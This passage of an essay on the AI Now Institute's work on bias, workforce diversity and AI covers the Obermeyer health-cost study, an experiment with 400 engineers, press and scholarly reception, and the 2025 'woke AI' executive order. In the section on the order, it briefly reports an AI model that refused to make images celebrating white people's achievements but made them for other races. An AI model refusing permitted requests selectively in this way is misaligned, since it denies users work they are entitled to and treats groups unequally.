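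This happened even though the algorithm didn't use race and was close to calibrated on costs. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An engineer who checked only whether the scores predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found almost nothing wrong. But the scores were badly calibrated for health, which the program was meant to improve.

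Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained their own models, and the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors could override the original algorithm but corrected only a small part of the bias.

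This is good evidence that the choice of what to predict caused the bias. It is not evidence about the people who made that choice, because the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* points out. Predicting costs was standard across the industry, and nonprofit hospitals, academics and government agencies did it too. Someone who had seen relatives struggle to get treatment might have objected, and so might anyone who knew the research on health disparities, which had documented lower spending on Black patients for at least two decades. The developer seems to have needed that knowledge more than a particular mix of engineers, although a more varied staff might have been more likely to have it.

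### An experiment with 400 engineers

One way to test whether diverse teams build less biased systems is to give different people the same task and compare the results. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this with about 400 machine-learning engineers in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). Around 80% were taking a university boot camp and the rest were freelancers. Each had to write an algorithm that predicted people's math test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

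The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received skewed training data, which *Biased programmers or biased data* (2020) describes as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit common expectations about who is good at math. Another received representative data. The other two received the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also got a plain-language paper on correcting for skewed samples. To check for discrimination directly, the researchers had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

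Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behavior, because those with good data worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse algorithms than those who got only the reminder.

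Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. But two engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same mistakes, especially if both were men. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore worked better than averaging those of two men. VentureBeat misread these findings and had to correct its headline and story.

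Suppose two engineers' algorithms make predictions whose random errors have the same variance, a measure of how widely they scatter, and r is the correlation between the errors. Averaging the predictions leaves (1 + r)/2 of the variance. If the engineers are similar and r is 0.8, 90% of it remains. If they are different and r is 0.4, 70% remains. Now suppose both algorithms also underestimate every woman's score by five points. The average does too, whatever r is. A mixed team therefore gets more accurate predictions, but a bias that all its members have picked up from the same data remains.

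This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against a simple version of the loop in which male engineers write their prejudices into code. But the evidence has limits. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to reveal anything but a large difference. The researchers could randomize the data but not the engineers' gender or race. Their "teams" were averages of two people's work, so teammates had no chance to talk each other out of bad ideas.

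More importantly, the researchers had already decided what to build, which data to use and what counted as success. The health-care algorithm went wrong at those steps, and West and colleagues would expect diversity to help most there. The experiment is strong evidence about writing code but provides little evidence about the decisions that come before it.

Labeling data is one of those earlier stages. Most people are worse at telling apart faces of other races than faces of their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. For this reason, *Age, gender and fine-grained ethnicity prediction using convolutional neural networks* used East Asian annotators to judge the age and ethnicity of people in a set of East Asian faces. This choice assumes that annotators' identities affect the labels, which is probably true for this task. How much their identities matter will depend on the task,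 since people are more likely to disagree about someone's ethnicity than about whether a photograph contains a bus.

### Systems that should not be built

Most of the cases so far involve systems that work worse for some people. West and colleagues argue, for several reasons, that some systems would be harmful even if they worked equally well for everyone, and "should not be built at all."

Accuracy can make a harmful use more effective. Whittaker and colleagues give the example of police who use good crime forecasts to harass communities of color, and accurate face recognition can make police surveillance more harmful in the same way. The writer Zoé Samudzi argues that it isn't progress to make Black people equally visible to software that the state will use against them. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that errors are dangerous too, because a false match can lead police to accuse an innocent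 person. Both arguments are right, and which danger is worse depends on what the police do with a correct match.

Other systems rest on a bad premise, such as those that developers claim can detect criminality, intelligence or sexual orientation from photographs of faces. West and colleagues compare these systems to race science, because both treat character as visible in the body. More diverse training data would make such a tool look more respectable but would not fix its premise. A tool that did detect sexual orientation might be worse than one that didn't, since a hostile government could use it to find gay people. West and colleagues also object to gender classifiers like those in *Gender Shades*, however accurate, because these treat gender as binary and visible from outside.

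Attempts to fix biased systems sometimes cause harm themselves. To improve face recognition for people going through gender transition, researchers collected transgender YouTubers' videos without their consent. Uber's identity check locked some transgender drivers out of their accounts. West and colleagues suggest letting drivers verify their identity another way, which would be cheaper and less invasive than collecting more images of faces.

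The last four of their recommendations are about AI systems:

9. Track and publish where organizations use AI systems and for what purpose.
10. Require rigorous testing in sensitive areas, with trials before release, independent audits and monitoring afterward.
11. Extend research on bias beyond technical debiasing to how people use AI in practice, with help from more disciplines.
12. Assess the risks to decide whether certain systems should be designed at all.

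These recommendations match the cases well. Buolamwini and Gebru found their error rates through independent testing, and an expert on health disparities could have warned the developer about costs. Publishing where employers use AI would help job applicants, who may never learn that software rejected them. The last recommendation is the weak point because it doesn't settle who assesses the risk, and a company that wants to sell a product will tend to find the risk acceptable.

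None of the four requires a company to change whom it employs, which is a problem for West and colleagues' claim that fixing biased systems requires addressing workforce diversity. A company with an all-male staff could adopt all four and probably improve its products considerably. But it might not choose to, because people whom a system is likely to harm have more reason to insist on testing it. This may be the best remaining argument for a link between workforce diversity and biased systems.

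Workers from underrepresented groups also need enough power for managers to listen to them. West and colleagues doubt that diversity alone would be enough, and they ask whether hiring different people would "necessarily address the deeper structural challenges" that AI poses to communities. For example, a diverse team could still build surveillance software for a police department, even if the software was accurate. West and colleagues say the goal shouldn't be simply to diversify a privileged class of technical workers. They put more hope in organized employees, such as those at Microsoft and Amazon who demanded that their companies drop contracts supporting US immigration enforcement.

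## How the work was received and what followed

Almost all the attention went to the 2019 report, which journalists mostly reduced to the claim that AI favors white men because white men build it. Scholars engaged with it more closely, and some thought that people who call for diversity ask too little of companies. Since 2025, the US government has treated some efforts to reduce bias as a source of bias, while AI Now has moved on to data centers, labor and corporate power.

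Rankin's own work had a smaller and mostly separate audience. The Nation and Public Books reviewed Rankin's history of computing. MIT Technology Review and Fortune covered the 2019 report without mentioning Rankin, whose first known work for AI Now appeared that December. Praise or criticism of the report is therefore not about Rankin's work.

### The press in April 2019

In MIT Technology Review's *AI's white guy problem isn't going away* (2019), Karen Hao repeated the report's figures on women and Black workers and summarized its case against the pipeline explanation. Hao also wrote that AI had "automated the biases of its creators", and gave the devaluing of women's résumés as an example. The phrase describes Amazon's hiring tool poorly, because the tool picked up its bias from old résumés. The only outside expert in the article, Jessie Daniels of the research institute Data & Society,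 agreed with the report. Hao covered the recommendations about pay and hiring but none of the four about AI systems.

In *How to Fix Artificial Intelligence’s Diversity Crisis*, Vanian (2019) wrote in Fortune that West and colleagues thought "a more diverse set of eyeballs" could fix the problem, though they had doubted that diversity alone would be enough. Vanian included Gebru's count of six Black people at a conference but left out the companies' figures on Black staff and the dispute about the pipeline. Neither Vanian nor Hao asked whether unequal workplaces cause biased systems, and neither quoted anyone who doubted it.

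Other outlets also strengthened the causal claim. In the Guardian article *'Disastrous' lack of diversity in AI industry perpetuates bias, study finds*, Paul (2019) wrote that, according to the report, AI's biases "can be largely attributed" to the field's lack of diversity. AI News (2019) wrote that AI Now had found that a mostly white male workforce "is causing bias in algorithms". Crawford had been more careful on Twitter, where she wrote that the two problems "are connected", as Packt Hub reported. The journalists' stronger wording was partly understandable, because West and colleagues wrote that tackling bias in technical systems "requires addressing workforce diversity", which is hard to read as a claim about correlation alone.

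Paul also mentioned that men made up 71% of applicants for AI jobs in the United States, according to the 2018 AI Index. If the other 29% were women, then the shares of women among AI research staff at Facebook (15%) and Google (10%) look low, which supports West and colleagues' criticism of the pipeline explanation. But the 71% covers AI jobs of every kind, and women may have been a smaller share of applicants for research posts, many of which require a doctorate.

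Some coverage of the report left out race. The World Economic Forum summarized it as an argument that a lack of gender diversity leads to failures that affect women, while Colorlines, a magazine about race, included the point that a focus on women tends to favor white women. In USA Today, Jessica Guynn covered AI products as well as the workforce. Her examples included software that analyzes job applicants' facial movements and a service that rates how likely babysitters are to abuse drugs. These are closer to West and colleagues' examples of systems that nobody should build, and a more diverse staff wouldn't necessarily improve them.

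### The argument among scholars

In *Gender, Race and Power*, its 2018 preview of the program, the AI Now Institute had promised a report and an academic paper. *Redistribution and Rekognition* (West, 2020) may be that paper. Its title plays on Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition product. West argues that computer scientists like precise, fixed categories, but that sorting people into categories is a use of power because it helps some people and hurts others. Researchers had responded to complaints about bias with statistical tests and fairness "toolkits", but West thinks these can't address all the ways algorithms reflect and amplify inequality.

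An engineer can use a fairness toolkit on a program that labels faces as male or female to make its error rates equal for men and women. The toolkit takes those two categories as given, so the engineer won't learn how the program treats someone who is neither. The test also won't show whether anyone needed software to guess people's gender.

West also restates the idea of a feedback loop between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory systems, and proposes studying it through "situated" inquiry, the study of particular people and settings. This is a sensible way to find out how a biased system came about, but showing that the loop is common would take many such studies.

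Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who teaches at the University of Washington, is more skeptical of diversity as a remedy. In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) doubts that diverse design teams will "axiomatically" make inclusive products. She doesn't cite the 2019 report. She criticizes companies such as Microsoft and IBM, and organizations such as the industry-supported Partnership on AI.

Hoffmann calls inclusion "an ethics of social change that does not upset the social order." She argues that after a company admits its product has harmed some group, it promises a more inclusive version, and people praise it for doing better. Its engineers remain the experts on what needs fixing, the company gets to collect more data, which is valuable, and people stop asking whether to build the product at all. For example, contractors for Google reportedly photographed homeless people and students to diversify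 a set of faces. After transgender users of the dating app Tinder complained of harassment, Tinder let people choose from more genders. Hoffmann grants that such control can reduce harm to individuals, but says it leaves them responsible for their own safety.

This describes a lot of corporate publicity well, but inclusion doesn't always protect a product. IBM responded to *Gender Shades* in 2018 by announcing a large collection of faces balanced by skin tone, gender and age. Two years later it said it would stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would no longer sell the technology to police. Hoffmann mentions this in a note and considers the long-term effect unclear.

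West and colleagues can accept much of Hoffmann's critique, since they also wanted companies to consider not building some systems. The critique is more of a problem for their eight workplace recommendations, because a company could follow all of them and keep selling the same surveillance software. Equal pay is still worth having, even if it doesn't improve the products.

Later scholars mostly took Hoffmann's argument further. Lelia Marie Hampton, a computer scientist at MIT, drew on Black feminism to question diversity as a solution and called for abolishing "algorithmic oppression". In *Rethinking Fairness* (2022), Weinberg surveyed and compared critiques of technical fairness work from fields as different as law and anthropology. According to the Social Science Research Council, Jenny Davis and Apryl Williams argue in their book *The Injustice of Fairness* that efforts toward fairness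 have been unsuccessful, and they propose "algorithmic reparation" instead.

"Unsuccessful" is too harsh a word for technical fixes. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a different prediction target would roughly double the Black share of the highest-risk patients, and Microsoft announced significant improvements in face recognition for darker skin after *Gender Shades*. These fixes matter to the patients and to anyone a face-recognition system might misidentify. West would presumably reply that statistical methods aren't enough alone. That is true, but it is a reason to add other kinds of work rather than to give up on the statistics.

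Another objection is that the diversity argument overstates the importance of who the developers are. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues supports this objection for writing code, but not for the earlier decisions about what to build. Who the developers are may matter less than whether they can get a manager to listen to an unwelcome opinion.

For many people, Timnit Gebru's departure from Google was a test of that last point. Gebru was co-leading the company's ethical AI team in November 2020 when managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and her job ended in early December. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. Her supporters saw a Black woman losing her job for criticizing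 the company's technology, much as the 2019 report would lead one to expect. The dispute is evidence about how much power such employees have, but the two accounts conflict on whether she was fired, and it can't show that her departure made Google's systems more biased. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to DAIR, the sociologist Alex Hanna directs research there on how the data behind new technologies worsens inequality.

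### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In it, he describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. His definition of DEI includes the use of concepts such as intersectionality and systemic racism, both central to the program Rankin led. The order restricts only what the government buys, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market.

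One example in the Federal Register (2025) text is an AI model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. If this is accurate, it is a real fault, and an engineer could find it with an ordinary fairness test that changes only the race in a prompt and compares the results.

Like West and colleagues, Trump holds that developers' values can end up in their products. But the order forbids developers only from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, and most of the bias described in the 2019 report was unintentional. The order covers large language models, which generate text, while the report was mostly about tools such as face recognition and hiring scores.

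Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies in December how to apply the order. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply at least:

1. A policy on acceptable use.
2. A summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores.
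3. Guidance for users.
4. A way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the vendor's instructions to the model, the results of its bias tests, or any changes it made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

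David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI. But Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out that the guidance reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. Some of it resembles what West and colleagues wanted, since they also asked for testing and disclosure, but the tests have a different purpose. Vought's example of a bias test is a pair of prompts on political topics, and the memo includes no request for error rates by race or sex.

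The order was still in force in late 2026, though one agency had softened its terms. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, drafted a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final version became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). The title quotes the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert who considers the original requirement unworkable.

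The agency can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know what this meant and that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they dislike. This seems like the main danger, because a vendor that can't tell what counts as ideological may avoid the subject of discrimination entirely.

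The Pentagon was less accommodating. In a memo dated October 20, it told its buyers that compliance with the order is mandatory and gave them contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The federal government has also opposed state rules on bias. Colorado lawmakers had planned to make companies test AI systems that affect hiring, housing and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law would force its chatbot to promote the state's views, and the Justice Department joined the suit. According to Genevieve Smith, who spoke at a panel described in the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, Colorado then weakened the bill substantially. The original version would have carried out much of what West and colleagues recommended on testing, so its weakening probably matters more to their cause than the federal purchasing rules do.

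### AI Now after the program

The program seems to have faded gradually. West presented the 2019 report at Indiana University in October 2020, the same month Rankin published "Whitewashing tech". In 2021, AI Now ran a series of essays on the vocabulary of AI, with entries on gender and caste. An article from May 2023 was again about AI's "diversity crisis". As of May 2026, the newest item on the AI Now Institute's list of work on inequality was from October 2023.

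By then, the AI Now Institute described the common theme of its publications as "confronting tech power". In July 2025, the day before Trump signed his order, it announced a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the administration's industry-backed plans. That December, it held an event on using policy to stop the expansion of data centers. In June 2026, West, now co-executive director, testified before the Senate Banking Committee, and Katie Wells, a senior fellow, testified before a House subcommittee on worker protections. In September, the institute advertised for an expert on land use.

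AI Now has also taken up AI safety. In April 2025 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, published a report on the national security risks of weakening safety frameworks. On this issue, at least, the institute and the many AI safety researchers who worry about catastrophes have reason to agree.

Other feminist scholars have also turned to resources and ownership. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio proposed adding environmental impact and consent to the seven principles of their 2020 book, *Data Feminism*. At the Clayman Institute's panel, D'Ignazio said she didn't think feminist AI was possible under the current political economy, and suggested changing who owns the data and the servers. That goes well beyond changing who works at the companies, but West and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that a handful of companies and university labs build almost all large AI systems.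 If those companies' owners and executives decide what to build, hiring different engineers will have a limited effect.
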